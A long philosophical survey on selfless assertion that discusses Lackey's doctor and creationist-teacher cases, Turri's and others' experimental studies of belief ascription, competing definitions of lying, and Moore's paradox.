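Lackey ends the story by denying that Sebastian believes or knows what he says, and in a note she calls him "utterly confused". He suspends judgement, believing neither that there is a link nor that there is none, whereas Stella believes the opposite of what she says. This makes it easier for a defender of the belief norm to argue that Sebastian believes his own assertion. The defender need only say that his doubt was never strong enough to make him stop believing what he had learned. To argue that Stella believes in evolution, the defender has to say that she holds contradictory beliefs or has lost her creationism without noticing.

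### Turri's four experiments

John Turri, who defends the knowledge norm, thinks this is how people naturally understand the story. He reported four experiments on the question in *Selfless Assertions* (2015). He recruited American adults online and paid them 30 cents for about two minutes' work. Each read one story and rated statements about it on a six-point scale from "Strongly Disagree" to "Strongly Agree". The percentages below count everyone who agreed at least somewhat.

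In the first experiment, 99 people read about Sebastian in nearly Lackey's own words. Turri left out her closing remark that Sebastian neither believes nor knows what he says, and changed "beliefs" to "convictions", to see what people would conclude for themselves. Some participants rated a statement that Sebastian believes, "at least on some level", that vaccines and autism are unconnected. The others rated the same statement with "knows" instead of "believes". Then everyone rated whether Sebastian should tell the parents that there is no connection.

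The second experiment repeated this with 51 new people, without the words "at least on some level". In the third, 150 people read about Stella and rated whether, at least on some level, she "believes", "knows" or "recognizes" that modern humans evolved. In the fourth, 50 people read a version of Sebastian's story that included the sentence "Sebastian does not believe that there is no connection." The story stayed on the screen while they answered.

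| Speaker | People | Wording of the question | Ascribed the mental state | Said the speaker should assert it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sebastian | 99 | "at least on some level" | 89% | 84% |
| Sebastian | 51 | without that phrase | 73% | 67% |
| Stella | 150 | "at least on some level" | 81% | 87% |
| Sebastian, said to lack the belief | 50 | "at least on some level" | 80% (believes), 74% (knows) | 76% |

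People agree with Lackey that Sebastian and Stella should say what they say, but they also think that both know it to be true, as the knowledge norm requires. Turri concludes that Lackey misdescribed the speakers. He adds that cases like these are basically the only distinctive reason anyone has given for a norm that does not require belief, so he sees no point in pursuing such norms further.

### What "at least on some level" measures

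Gaszczyk (2019), in *A Critique of Turri's Experimental Research on Selfless Assertions*, objects that the phrase "at least on some level" makes it unclear which mental state people have in mind when they agree that someone believes a claim. When Turri removed the phrase, agreement fell by 16 points, and more than a quarter of the participants declined to say that Sebastian believed or knew what he said.

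The phrase may not explain all of that fall. In the same experiment, agreement that Sebastian should tell the parents fell by 17 points, even though the wording of that statement had not changed. With only 51 people, each figure has a margin of error of about 12 or 13 points, and this group may have been more reluctant to agree with anything. Gaszczyk also says that Turri asked about knowledge only with the phrase, but the second experiment asked about it without the phrase. Participants' agreement that Sebastian knew averaged 4.28 out of 6, close to the average of 4.12 among others who were asked whether he believed. Gaszczyk's prediction that barely half would say so if the story also denied the belief remains untested.

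Turri chose the phrase because of an earlier dispute about whether knowledge requires belief. Myers-Schulz and Schwitzgebel (2010), in *Knowing That P Without Believing That P*, argued that it does not always. In one of their stories, Kate has studied hard for a history exam, but she panics at the last question, which asks when Queen Elizabeth died. She can't recall the date, so she decides to guess and writes "1603", which is correct. When asked whether Kate *knew* the date, 87% of respondents said yes, but only 37% of a separate group said she *believed* that Elizabeth died in 1603.

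Buckwalter, Rose and Turri (2013), in *Belief through thick and thin*, explain this gap by distinguishing two kinds of belief. A person has a *thin* belief if she represents a claim as true and stores it as information. A *thick* belief also requires something like endorsing the claim emotionally, avowing it or acting on it. Their example is Stewart, whose parents taught him that the earth is at the centre of the universe. At university he learns all the evidence that the earth goes round the sun and gets a perfect score for explaining it, but he has always accepted what his parents told him. He seems to have a thin belief that the earth goes round the sun, but not a thick one. On this account, people who deny that Kate believes the date are thinking of thick belief, and asking whether she believes it "on some level" leads them to consider thin belief instead.

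Stewart is very similar to Stella, so Turri's figures may show only that people ascribe thin beliefs to selfless speakers. Thin belief may require very little. Buckwalter and colleagues remark that it would sound odd to say a computer "believes" the information it represents, but much less odd to say it "on some level" thinks it. Stella may not even have a thin belief in evolution. She certainly represents the *evidence* as favouring it, but someone can do that while taking the theory to be false.

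The belief norm was supposed to explain why it is so odd to assert something and add "but I don't believe it". If thin belief is enough to satisfy the norm, Sebastian could add those words, meaning that he lacks thick belief, and still comply. A defender of the norm who settles for thin belief would then need another explanation of why the addition sounds wrong.

The figures for knowledge do not settle whether people think Sebastian believes there is no link, either. *Knowledge without belief* reports five studies in which people could judge what someone knows before judging what that person believes. Someone who says that Sebastian knows there is no link may therefore have formed no view on whether he believes it.

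### Can Stella believe both?

Turri's participants read that Stella's faith includes a belief in creationism and in the falsity of evolutionary theory, yet 81% of them said that on some level she believed, knew or recognised that humans evolved. Gaszczyk objects that this gives her contradictory beliefs, and that Turri does not explain how she could hold them. Gaszczyk would have asked participants whether Stella believes in creationism, partly to check that they had followed the story. Tebben thinks charity counts against interpreting her as believing both, and finds it hard to imagine what it would be to believe that creationism is both true and false.

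However, people do attribute contradictory attitudes to others. Rose, Buckwalter and Turri (2014), in *When Words Speak Louder Than Actions*, tested this with a story about Capgras syndrome, a rare condition in which a patient insists that an impostor has replaced someone close to him. After a brain injury, Don tells his wife Katherine every day that she is an impostor, but he still eats with her, goes to the cinema with her and sleeps in the same bed. The same participants tended to agree both that Don *thinks* Katherine is an impostor and that he *thinks* she is his wife. When the question used "believes", they agreed only about the impostor. Turri's wording for Stella may have produced the same pattern, with participants attributing to her a full belief in creationism and a thin one in evolution.

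More recent research suggests that people might not see a contradiction at all. In *Evidence for Multiple Kinds of Belief in Theory of Mind*, Vesga, Van Leeuwen and Lombrozo (2025) argue from three studies with 1,843 American adults that people distinguish beliefs whose purpose is to track the truth from those with other purposes, such as showing loyalty to a group. In their example, two people believe that a Republican will win the next election. Jane believes it because of her research into American politics, and Jack because of his political identity and what the belief signals to his friends. An observer would expect Jane to change her mind more readily if the evidence changed. Stella's creationism rests on faith and she admits that the evidence is against it, so participants may have seen it as more like Jack's belief and her view of evolution as more like Jane's. To test this, an experimenter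 would have to ask the same people about both beliefs.

### Why people say that she should tell the class

The 87% who said that Stella should tell her pupils that humans evolved may have been thinking of the children's education. Turri suspected this, so he also asked how morally good or bad it would be not to tell schoolchildren. About 82% said that it would be bad, and the most common answer was "Very bad". The worse people thought it would be, the more strongly they agreed that Stella should speak, with a correlation of 0.62 in size, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. The correlation was only 0.26 between saying that Stella should speak and saying that she believed, knew or recognized that humans evolved. Participants' answers therefore seem to reflect their views on teaching more than any rule about assertion.

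Turri did not ask the moral question about Sebastian, but it arises there too. The story mentions his obligation to his patients, and a wrong answer could put a baby at risk. Gaszczyk points out that people expect doctors to answer according to the best medical evidence. People may therefore think Sebastian should say the words, yet not regard his words as an assertion of his own opinion.

To separate the job from the assertion, Gaszczyk suggests also asking whether Stella can tell her husband at home that she believes humans did not evolve. He expects people to treat this as an ordinary assertion and the lesson as a different act, with a weaker commitment. The comparison would be useful, but it changes both what Stella says and where she says it. It would be more informative to ask about the variants in which Stella tells her own children that humans evolved, or a man with no medical role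 tells strangers that vaccines are safe. If people approved of those assertions too, professional duty could not be the reason for their approval.

### What readers infer and what the story stipulates

Tebben thinks that Turri's results are irrelevant to Lackey's argument. Lackey stipulated that Sebastian lacks the belief, then asked whether his assertion is proper. She never claimed that readers would infer that he lacks it. Turri did not explicitly tell participants about this condition in the first three experiments, and most participants in the fourth rejected it. Either way, they were judging a different case from Lackey's. It may be unusual for someone who talks like Stella not to believe what she says, but it seems possible, and an author may stipulate anything possible.

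Tebben allows that an experiment could count against Lackey in two ways. Participants might accept that the speaker lacks the belief but still judge the assertion improper. Or someone might supply an argument that a person must believe whatever others interpret them as believing, which would make Lackey's story incoherent. Some of Donald Davidson's work seems to suggest such a principle, but Tebben notes that Davidson was concerned with interpreting a person's whole system of beliefs and desires, which is very different from answering a question about a short story.

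This is a good answer to the claim that Sebastian *must* believe what he says, but it leaves another problem for Lackey. Her case against the knowledge norm depends on readers judging that the assertion is proper. If readers cannot help imagining that Sebastian believes what he says, they may be approving of an ordinary, knowledgeable doctor. Stipulating that he lacks the belief cannot ensure that readers respond to the case as stipulated. In Turri's first experiment, people who ascribed belief or knowledge to Sebastian more strongly also agreed more strongly that he should speak, with a correlation of 0.65. This fits the suspicion, although it could also mean that some people agree more strongly with whatever they read.

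The fourth experiment comes closest to testing this. Ten of its 50 participants did not agree that Sebastian believed what he said, and twelve did not agree that he should tell the parents. If these were largely the same people, the approval that Lackey relies on would seem to depend on readers ignoring her stipulation. If they were different people, her argument would gain some support. Turri does not report how far the two groups overlapped, and both are very small. The added sentence is also easy to misread, because "does not believe that there is no connection" contains two negatives.

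### Assertion as a cue to belief

Turri responds to the point about stipulation by arguing that some stipulations are too hard for readers to accept. Even very young children assume by default that people believe what they say, and adults treat an assertion as strong evidence of belief. He thinks simpler and less emotional stories would not help, because an author cannot stop readers from attributing the belief just by saying that the speaker lacks it. Thought experiments about mental states should therefore not conflict with the basic principles people use to understand one another.

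His evidence includes the experiments about Don. When Don told Katherine every day that she was an impostor, participants tended to say that he believed it, even though he went on living with her as his wife. When he said it only once, they tended to say that he didn't. Sebastian and Stella also make their assertions only once, so the assertion alone probably doesn't explain why so many people thought they believed what they said. Participants also read that Sebastian was a leading researcher who "recognizes and appreciates" what the evidence shows, and that description may have influenced them as much as his reply did.

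In *Behavioral Circumscription and the Folk Psychology of Belief*, Rose, Machery and colleagues (2017) presented Don's story to 26 groups of people in 22 countries. Of more than 5,500 participants, 91% said that Don believed his wife was an impostor in the version where he also avoided her, and 80% said so in the version where he went on living with her as before. Only in Iran and in the Chinese city of Guangzhou were people more or less divided about the second version. The researchers propose that people consider sincere assertions first, and look at behaviour only when there are none. The drop from 91% to 80% suggests that behaviour still has some influence even when there is a sincere assertion. The proposal is also hard to apply to Sebastian, because it covers only *sincere* assertions. If a sincere assertion is one that the speaker believes, we must decide whether Sebastian believes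 what he says before we can apply the rule to him.

In *Justified True Belief revisited*, Fischer, Erhardt and colleagues (2026) asked 1,295 American adults whether a man called Steve knew various scientific claims. They varied whether the claim was true, how good his grounds were and whether he was confident or uncertain. Confidence mattered most. When Steve was confident of a true claim about astrophysics, over 70% said he knew it, even if his scientific evidence was weak. When he was uncertain, strong scientific evidence for a true claim raised the figure to only about 31%.

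Sebastian is also uncertain of a true claim for which he has excellent evidence, but 74% of the participants in Turri's fourth experiment said that on some level he knew it. His assertion may account for part of this difference, but the two cases differ in other ways too. Sebastian did the research himself and used to be convinced by it, whereas Steve has only heard about his claims. Fischer and colleagues also did not ask what Steve knew "on some level". A cleaner test would use two versions of Sebastian's story, one that includes his reply to the parents and one that stops just before it.

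To the extent that people ascribe belief from what someone says, their ascriptions cannot settle whether a selfless speaker believes it, because they would also ascribe belief to a convincing liar if they had only her words to go on. Sebastian's actions when nobody is asking for his opinion are better evidence. If he had a second child and could not bring himself to have it vaccinated, that would be a strong reason to think his doubts were sincere, whatever he told the parents at the check-up.

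## Two teachers who say what they think false: is either lying?

If Sebastian's doubts are sincere, he tells the parents something he does not believe. Stella tells her class something she believes to be false. Statements like these are normally lies, but Lackey holds that neither speaker is lying. She has used Stella's case to attack the definitions of lying that most philosophers now favour.

### Lying with and without an intention to deceive

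The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Lying and Deception* (2008) gives the traditional definition of lying as telling another person something you believe is false, intending them to believe it. The statement does not have to be false. In Jean-Paul Sartre's story *The Wall*, a prisoner, Pablo Ibbieta, tells his captors that a comrade is hiding in the cemetery. Ibbieta believes this is false, but it turns out to be true. He still lied by the traditional definition, so Stella cannot clear herself of lying just by pointing out that humans did evolve from *Homo erectus*.

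Philosophers call a definition of lying *deceptionist* if it requires an intention to deceive. Most recent definitions are *non-deceptionist*, largely because of bald-faced lies, which the liar does not expect to fool anyone. In Thomas Carson's example, a dean knows that a student cheated in an exam, and the student knows that the dean knows. But the dean never punishes students who deny cheating, so the student says, "I didn't cheat." He seems to be lying, though he has no hope of changing the dean's mind.

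Non-deceptionists therefore say that a lie is simply an insincere assertion. They disagree about what makes a statement an assertion, and about how insincere it has to be:

- Carson says that a liar *warrants* a statement, or implicitly promises that it is true, while believing that it is false or probably false. On a broader wording, it is enough that she does not believe it.
- Fallis (2009), in *What is Lying?*, says that a liar states what she believes to be false while believing that a norm of conversation forbids her to do so.
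- Roy Sorensen says that a liar asserts what she does not believe.
- Andreas Stokke says that a liar proposes to add something she believes to be false to the *common ground*, the information that people in a conversation treat as shared.
- Emanuel Viebahn and Neri Marsili say that a liar commits herself to something she believes to be false. Viebahn stresses that she cannot later consistently deny having said it, and Marsili that others may criticise her if it is false and expect her to defend it.

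All of these definitions are meant to separate lies from jokes and performances. By Fallis's definition, for example, an actor's lines are not lies, because the norm against saying what one believes to be false does not apply to them.

### Lackey's case against the non-deceptionists

In *Lies and Deception* (2013), Lackey argues that the definitions of Carson, Fallis and Sorensen all make Stella a liar. Stella believes what she says is false, she gives no sign that she is joking, and people expect a speaker in a biology lesson to mean what she says. The other definitions seem to give the same result. Stella invites the class to treat human evolution as shared information, she would have to defend it if a pupil objected, and she could not deny having said it. Lackey thinks Stella is clearly not lying, and concludes that philosophers were wrong to separate lying from deception. She adds that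 the separation prevents them from using an obvious explanation of why lying is normally wrong.

Carson has one way to avoid calling Stella a liar. Some of his formulations require a lie to be false, and what she says is true. But this is an odd reason to clear her, since she would be a liar if the science turned out to be mistaken. It is also unclear whether ordinary speakers think lies must be false. John Turri and a co-author reported in 2015 that they do, but Wiegmann and colleagues did not replicate the result a year later.

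Lackey cannot just return to the traditional definition, because it may count Stella as a liar too. Stella believes that evolutionary theory is false, and a teacher normally wants her pupils to believe the lesson. Lackey says that Stella does not aim to give her pupils a false belief. Perhaps Stella aims only to teach them what the evidence supports, and merely foresees that they will believe it. But that is a very fine distinction when she tells nine-year-olds flatly that humans evolved. A variant drawn from Bernard Williams requires the speaker to intend her hearers to think that *she* believes what she says. Stella seems not to care whether her pupils think that, so the variant seems not to count her as a liar. But it doesn't count the cheating student as a liar either, and Lackey agrees with the non-deceptionists that he is one.

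She therefore proposes a weaker deceptionist definition, on which a person lies if she states something she believes to be false and intends to be *deceptive* in stating it. In Lackey's sense, a person is deceptive if she aims to conceal information about the matter, even if she does not try to create a false belief. Withholding information, by contrast, is just failing to provide it. Suppose an owner is looking for a new home for a puppy that is not housebroken. She withholds this information if a visitor does not ask about it and she does not mention it, but she conceals it if she hurriedly throws away the training pads before the visitor arrives.

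Lackey thinks that Stella only withholds her creationism. Stella considers it no more relevant to the lesson than her favourite part of evolutionary theory, and we can imagine her telling the children about it if they asked. If she instead kept quiet because the school would dismiss her, Lackey agrees that she would be concealing her view and therefore lying. So the same sentence from a teacher with the same beliefs can be a lie or not, depending on why she leaves out her own view. This is awkward for Lackey's earlier case of Mrs Smith, whose school tells its staff to keep their views on evolution to themselves. If Mrs Smith would refuse to tell a pupil her view when asked, she looks more like someone who conceals it.

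Lackey also thinks that the rival definitions fail to count some liars as lying. In her example, Fran wants to break up Sam and Betty without taking the blame. Fran believes that Betty is faithful, but she tells Sam that Betty is cheating on him, then adds that he should not rely on her word. Lackey says that Fran lies without warranting anything, whereas Carson's definition requires a liar to warrant what she says. Carson had already replied to a similar example that such a remark may weaken a speaker's assurance without removing it, in which case she still lies. Schäfer (2024), in *It's not a lie if you're not intending to be deceptive*, a master's thesis at the University of Vienna, notes that Fran's remark is ambiguous. She may mean that she is unsure, or only that she does not want Sam to name her as his source. Her case is therefore a weaker objection than Stella's.

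### Fallis's replies

Fallis had discussed a creationist teacher before Lackey used the case against him. Fallis holds that a norm can apply to someone who has a good reason to break it. Police officers who falsely tell a suspect that his fingerprints are on the murder weapon are lying, even if the need for a confession excuses them. Similarly, a driver who rushes an injured friend to hospital at 70 miles an hour breaks a 35-mile-an-hour speed limit. On this view, Stella tells an excusable lie.

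The philosopher Paul Grice listed several norms that make conversation work, including "do not say what you believe to be false" and "do not say that for which you lack adequate evidence". Stella would break the second norm if she taught what she believes about the origin of humans, so she breaks the first instead. For readers who feel that she does not lie at all, Fallis suggests that his definition of lying could exempt speakers who break the first norm in order to respect the second.

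Lackey calls the exception ad hoc. It is not completely arbitrary, because it picks out people who put the evidence before their own convictions, which is what makes an assertion selfless. But Fallis does not explain why a clash with another norm of conversation keeps a statement from being a lie, while a clash with the demands of police work does not. Stella could also avoid the clash by saying nothing about human origins or saying only what the evidence supports.

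Fallis (2015) replies to Lackey that bald-faced lies are not deceptive in any plausible sense. Lackey says that the cheating student conceals information by refusing to confess, but the dean already knows what he did. If refusing to confess counts as concealing, it is hard to see why Stella's silence about her creationism does not, since her pupils really are unaware of it. Lackey needs a sense of "conceal" that includes the student but excludes Stella. Lackey can appeal to their aims, because the student wants to keep a confession off the record and Stella has nothing similar to protect. But then whether a speaker is concealing something depends on motives that the hearers may be unable to discover.

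Krstić (2021) makes the same point with Pinocchio, whose nose grows when he lies. Someone in his position could lie to reveal the truth, and so would conceal nothing. Krstić notes that Lackey could reply that something other than the statement itself reveals the truth.

Non-deceptionists can also explain why lying is usually wrong. In *Lies, Harm, and Practical Interests*, Stokke (2016) argues that lying is not wrong in itself, and that different lies are wrong for different reasons. Many are wrong because they deceive, but the student's lie may be wrong because it obstructs justice. If Stokke is right, a lie with none of these bad features need not be wrong, so a philosopher could call Stella a liar without criticising her. This weakens Lackey's counterexample, because some readers who deny that Stella lies may only mean that she does nothing wrong.

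### Does Lackey's own definition convict Stella?

Schäfer argues that it does. She finds three tests in Lackey's remarks for distinguishing concealing information from withholding it: whether the speaker tries to hide it, whether it is relevant, and whether the speaker would keep it secret if asked. Stella doesn't try to hide the information, since she just teaches what is in the textbook. But Schäfer thinks it is relevant and that Stella would keep it secret if asked.

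Schäfer argues that Stella's belief is relevant because creationism and evolutionary theory give incompatible answers to the same question. Stella's creationism is why she thinks the lesson is false, so it can hardly be as irrelevant as her taste in hummus. As for secrecy, Schäfer imagines a pupil asking Stella whether she believes what she has just said. If Stella answers that she thinks it is false, another pupil may ask why she said it, and whether school is supposed to tell them the truth. Stella would lose much of the children's trust, which gives her a reason to keep her view to herself.

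The point about relevance is the better of the two, but it depends on what the information should be relevant to. Stella's faith is not evidence about where humans came from, as she admits, so children who want to know about human origins lose nothing by not hearing about it. But her faith is relevant to whether she means what she tells them. The argument about secrecy shows that Stella would have a motive to conceal her view, but not that she acts on it. Lackey's definition concerns what the speaker intends, and Lackey can stipulate that Stella would answer honestly and accept the loss of trust, though a real teacher in her position might well not.

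Schäfer also shows how Fallis's definition could clear Stella without any exemption. Immanuel Kant thought that people who hold an office should follow its rules while performing it and speak their own minds as citizens. If Stella sees her job this way, she may believe that a different norm governs the classroom, one that requires her to assert whatever current science best supports, regardless of her own view. She would then not believe she is breaking any norm against saying what she believes to be false. Schäfer does not recommend this solution, because it makes truth in schools and universities a matter of following the institution's rules. It also would not cover Stella if she told her own children at home that humans evolved. Schäfer prefers the mouthpiece reading, on which the school makes the assertion and Stella only delivers it.

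### The doctor who only doubts

Sebastian is easier to defend, because he only suspends judgement. Fallis, Stokke, Viebahn, Marsili and Lackey all require a liar to believe that what she says is false, so none of them can count him as a liar, whatever he intends. If he hid his doubts because he feared that the parents would refuse the vaccine, he would be concealing something, but he still would not be lying by Lackey's definition.

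Other definitions require less. Sorensen's definition and the broader wording of Carson's require only that the speaker does not believe what she asserts. Seana Shiffrin says that agnostics who assert something without qualification tell lies. Whether Sebastian lies under the traditional definition depends on how it is worded. In Arnold Isenberg's version, a lie is a statement by someone "who does not believe it", made so that someone else will believe it. Sebastian does not believe what he tells the parents and presumably wants them to believe it, so by that version he lies.

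Pepp reports in *Truth Serum, Liar Serum, and Some Problems about Saying what You Think* that Jennifer Saul would call it bullshitting, not lying, to assert something one is unsure of. That label doesn't fit Sebastian either, because bullshitters, in Harry Frankfurt's account, do not care whether what they say is true. Sebastian discounts his own state of mind because he cares about the truth and thinks that state is a poor guide to it. He has excellent evidence for what he says, but definitions that make him a liar treat him like someone who asserts the first thing that comes into his head.

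Pepp's main concern is that it can be unclear what a speaker believes even when it is clear whether she is being truthful. In one example, a British professor judges from the evidence that foreign degrees are as good as British ones, but her hiring decisions show that, deep down, she believes British degrees are better. She tells a newspaper that British universities are the best in the world, hoping to prevent funding cuts. She seems to be lying, although in a sense she believes what she says. Pepp adds that if the professor had said the degrees were equally good, it would seem wrong to call her untruthful.

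That second statement is very close to a selfless assertion, because the professor would be saying what the evidence supports despite a contrary conviction that the evidence has not removed. If she would be truthful, then so, it seems, is Martin, the juror who says that the defendant is innocent although he cannot shake the feeling that he is guilty. Both speak in line with their considered judgement. The comparison doesn't show that Stella is truthful, since she would still reject evolution if she considered whether it is true. Pepp later finds problems with the proposal that untruthfulness depends on what a speaker would consciously reject, so the proposal cannot serve as a full definition, but it does explain why Stella looks more like a liar than Lackey's other speakers.

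### The physics teacher and the Bohr atom

Teachers also say things they believe to be false for the more ordinary reason that the truth is too difficult. *Lying by explaining* (Gaszczyk and Krogulska, 2024) gives the example of John, a physics teacher working at a summer camp for primary school children. He explains the atom using the Bohr model, in which electrons travel round the nucleus in circular orbits. He knows that atoms are not like this, but he thinks a more accurate model would only confuse the children. *The Science of Discworld*, which Terry Pratchett co-wrote, calls this kind of simplification a "lie-to-children".

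John disbelieves the Bohr model because of the evidence and teaches it because children can follow it, so he is not making a selfless assertion. He leaves his pupils with a false belief that he could have corrected, whereas Stella's pupils come to believe something true that she does not believe herself.

Gaszczyk and Krogulska nevertheless think John explains the atom properly. On the view they favour, a partly false account can give someone a real but limited understanding, which later teaching can improve. They cite research by McKagan and colleagues (2008) suggesting that students may understand more exact theories better if they start with simpler, false ones. They conclude that John is insincere, because he says what he believes is false, but is not lying.

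Most non-deceptionists seem to have to say that John is lying. He proposes to make the circular orbits common ground, and he cannot deny having described them. Marsili's definition might not count him as lying, because it is not obvious that anyone should criticise him if the model is false. But Gaszczyk and Krogulska compare him with a second John, who gives the same lesson to deceive the children about the atom. The second John is clearly lying. A definition that excludes the first John because he does not really assert anything must also exclude the second.

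Some deceptionist definitions also fail to separate the two Johns. If lying only requires a speaker to say what she disbelieves and to try to get others to believe it, both Johns lie. Gaszczyk and Krogulska think that Lackey's definition separates them, because the first John does not aim to conceal anything. Whether he does depends on details the story leaves out, such as what he would say if a child asked whether electrons really move in circles. They also mention Andrew Peet's definition, on which a liar's insincere assertion must show poor character in her as a source of information. Only the first John shows good character in this respect. On Peet's definition, Stella and Sebastian are presumably not lying either.

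If the well-meaning John is not lying, it must be because of his good purpose, since he has no evidence for what he says. Stella also has a good purpose, so a reader who feels that she is not lying may be responding to her concern for the children, and might feel the same if the evidence for evolution were poor.

### Three experiments on false explanations

Gaszczyk and Krogulska tested whether ordinary speakers distinguish the two Johns. In the first experiment, 120 residents of the United States and Britain each read two stories, one about John and one about Mary, a biology teacher who tells children that humans descended from apes, although she knows that humans and great apes in fact share an ancestor. Half of the participants read versions in which the teachers wanted to make the lesson easier to understand, and the other half read versions in which they wanted to deceive the children.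 Everyone then rated the statement that the teacher "is lying" on a six-point scale from 1 ("strongly agree") to 6 ("strongly disagree").

The second experiment repeated this with two new stories and 120 new people, but a technical fault lost one of their answers. In one story, Stan says the planets move in circles although he knows their orbits are elliptical. In the other, Jane teaches Newton's laws of motion although she knows Einstein's theories are more accurate. The table gives the share of participants who agreed at least somewhat that the teacher was lying.

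| What the teacher says | Teacher wants to help | Teacher wants to deceive |
|---|---|---|
| Electrons travel in circular orbits | 32% | 70% |
| Humans descended from apes | 43% | 78% |
| Planets travel in circular orbits | 57% | 90% |
| Newton's laws explain motion | 37% | 78% |

In every story, the intention to deceive raised the figure by at least 33 percentage points. The average rating fell from 3.83 to 2.69 in the first experiment and from 3.58 to 2.51 in the second.

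The third experiment gave the stories about John and Jane to 179 people. It added a version that did not mention the teacher's intention, and a seven-point scale that let people neither agree nor disagree. The average rating was 2.88 when the teacher wanted to deceive, 4.08 when the teacher wanted to help and 4.29 when the story did not mention the intention. The last two figures did not differ significantly, so people seem to assume that a teacher means well unless they learn otherwise.

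These results are a problem for the view that a lie, as people ordinarily use the word, is just an insincere assertion, because intention clearly affects whether people call a statement a lie. But the results do not show that people think well-meaning teachers tell the truth. More than half said that Stan was lying even when he wanted to help, perhaps because he could so easily have said "elliptical". In the third experiment, the average rating for well-meaning teachers was almost exactly at the midpoint of the scale, which is closer to indecision than to a judgment that they were not lying.

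The wording may also have enlarged the effect. In the hostile versions, the teacher "wants to deceive" the children, which comes close to giving participants the answer. In the first experiment, a third of those who read the well-meaning versions did not agree that the teacher knew the explanation was false, although the stories said so. Gaszczyk and Krogulska kept these people in the analysis and report that the main results were similar without them.

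These experiments didn't include a teacher like Stella. The results suggest that many people would excuse her because she means well, but her case differs from Mary's. What Stella says is true, which could make people less willing to call it a lie. She also rejects the whole theory she teaches, which could make them more willing.

Assuming that each of the three speakers asserts the claim outright and on their own behalf, and that John wants to help, the definitions differ on who is lying as follows.

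| Definition | Stella, who disbelieves it | Sebastian, who only doubts it | John, who knows it is false |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traditional | lies, if she wants the class to believe it | does not lie, except on Isenberg's wording | lies, if he wants the class to believe it |
| Carson | lies, unless a lie must be false | lies only on the broader wording, and not if a lie must be false | lies |
| Fallis | lies, unless the exemption applies | does not lie | lies |
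| Sorensen | lies | lies | lies |
| Stokke, Viebahn and Marsili | lies | does not lie | lies, with Marsili a possible exception |
| Lackey | does not lie, unless she conceals her view | does not lie | does not lie, unless he conceals the truth |
| Peet | does not lie | does not lie | does not lie |

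## "The skywalk is safe, but I do not believe it": how language models judge such a speaker

Stella could tell her class her position in one sentence: "Modern day Homo sapiens evolved from Homo erectus, but I don't believe that they did." Both halves are true and she has good grounds for each, but the sentence sounds absurd, like other examples of Moore's paradox. It still sounds absurd with the halves reversed, as the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes. The facts themselves are not absurd, since anyone else could say that humans evolved from Homo erectus and that Stella doesn't believe it. If she later changed her mind, she could say that they did and that she once didn't believe it.

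A belief norm explains the absurdity much as the knowledge norm explains "but I don't know that it is", because believing the first half would make the second false. Lackey can't use this explanation, because on her view Stella may properly assert the first half without believing it. Stella may also assert the second half, which is a fact about her own mind. Lackey therefore has to explain why Stella should not assert the two together.

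### Lackey's answer

*Unreasonable Selflessness* (Borges and Medeiros 2016) quotes Lackey as conceding that such sentences satisfy her Reasonable to Believe Norm when the speaker is selfless. She rules them out in most conversations with a separate rule against misleading people. *Lackey on Moore's Paradox* (McGlynn 2008) quotes her as saying that if Sebastian, the doctor, told the parents that there was no link but that he didn't believe it, they would probably either form no belief, because the odd remark confused them, or form false beliefs while trying to explain it.

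McGlynn objects that Lackey's explanation assumes that such sentences already sound odd. A theory might explain why the sentences sound contradictory although they are consistent, why they sound odd, or only why people should not assert them. Lackey introduces the paradox as a problem of the first kind, but her rule explains only why people should not assert the sentences.

Borges and Medeiros add that a remark can confuse hearers without striking them as close to nonsense, as when it is in a language they don't speak. They prefer the explanation that a speaker represents herself as knowing what she asserts, since nobody could know both halves of Stella's sentence.

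Borges and Medeiros also use Lackey's concession to argue against selfless assertion itself. Suppose that Stella's assertion about evolution is proper. It is also proper for her to say that she doesn't believe it, so Lackey must allow her to say both together. On Lackey's account of reasonableness, Stella's evidence would then have to make the combined sentence likely to be true. But they count the falsity of evolutionary theory as part of her evidence, because she believes it, so the sentence has zero probability on that evidence. They conclude that her original assertion was improper.

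That argument fails because it counts Stella's belief as evidence. She admits that her creationism rests on faith, and Sebastian does not even believe the opposite of what he says. A better reason to doubt that the whole sentence is reasonable to believe is that anyone who came to believe it would make its second half false. But Lackey could accept this, withdraw her concession and say that Stella may assert each half but not the two together. In an example from Borges and Medeiros themselves, a host with 150 confirmed guests may reasonably say of each one that he or she will come, but not that all 150 will.

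Willard-Kyle's norm forbids asserting what one is not in a position to know. Sebastian is in a position to know that vaccines don't cause autism and that he doesn't believe it, but nobody could know the combined sentence, so the norm forbids asserting it. The norm doesn't explain everything, because Sebastian would sound almost as strange if he said the two halves in consecutive sentences.

### Luke at the Grand Canyon

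Fileva and Brakel (2018), in *Just another article on Moore's paradox, but we don't believe that*, deny that such sentences are always absurd. In their example, Luke visits the Grand Canyon Skywalk, a glass structure that extends 70 feet from the rim. He trusts its engineers, has watched many people cross safely and lets his own children cross, but he is too frightened to follow them. Fileva and Brakel think he can rationally say, "It is safe, but I don't believe it is."

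They explain this by saying that the two halves of the statement have different grounds. A claim about the world should rest on reasons that other people can share, and Luke has plenty of those. A report of his own belief can also reflect how things seem to him, and the drop under the glass seems deadly to him because of automatic processes that an engineer's report can't stop. He may therefore say that the skywalk is safe and that he doesn't believe it, but his fear doesn't entitle him to say that it is unsafe. This is close to Lackey's view that assertions should follow the evidence even when the speaker's beliefs don't.

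A sceptic could reply that Luke does believe the skywalk is safe and only has a gut feeling that it isn't. Fileva and Brakel answer that he acts on the feeling, unlike someone who trembles at a monster in a film but stays in her seat. Their answer is not conclusive, since frightened people often refuse to do things they believe are safe. The dispute resembles the earlier one about whether Sebastian still believes "on some level" what his research taught him.

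Sebastian is more like Luke than Stella is. Fileva and Brakel compare Luke with a philosopher who is sure that there are objective moral truths but writes in an encyclopedia that the question is open. They see no paradox if she writes this only to respect the norms of assertion and privately thinks that her opponents are blind to the truth, because the public reasons do not move her at all. Lackey's original Stella may be in that position. Fileva and Brakel also require a rational person to respond to strong evidence of harm. Luke loses little by staying on the rim, but a Sebastian who refused to vaccinate a second child would fail this requirement.

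### How people judge the sentences

Two recent studies asked ordinary people about Moorean sentences. *Moore perspective-taking* (van Elswyk and Rubio-Fernández, 2026) reports six experiments with 600 participants. People found "It is raining, but I don't think that" more acceptable than "It is raining, but it isn't", but less acceptable than "It is raining, but it's okay". Acceptability rose when the first half expressed a perspective other than the speaker's, as in "The train arrives at noon, but I think it won't", where the speaker seems to be reporting the timetable. Even these sentences were less acceptable than ordinary ones.

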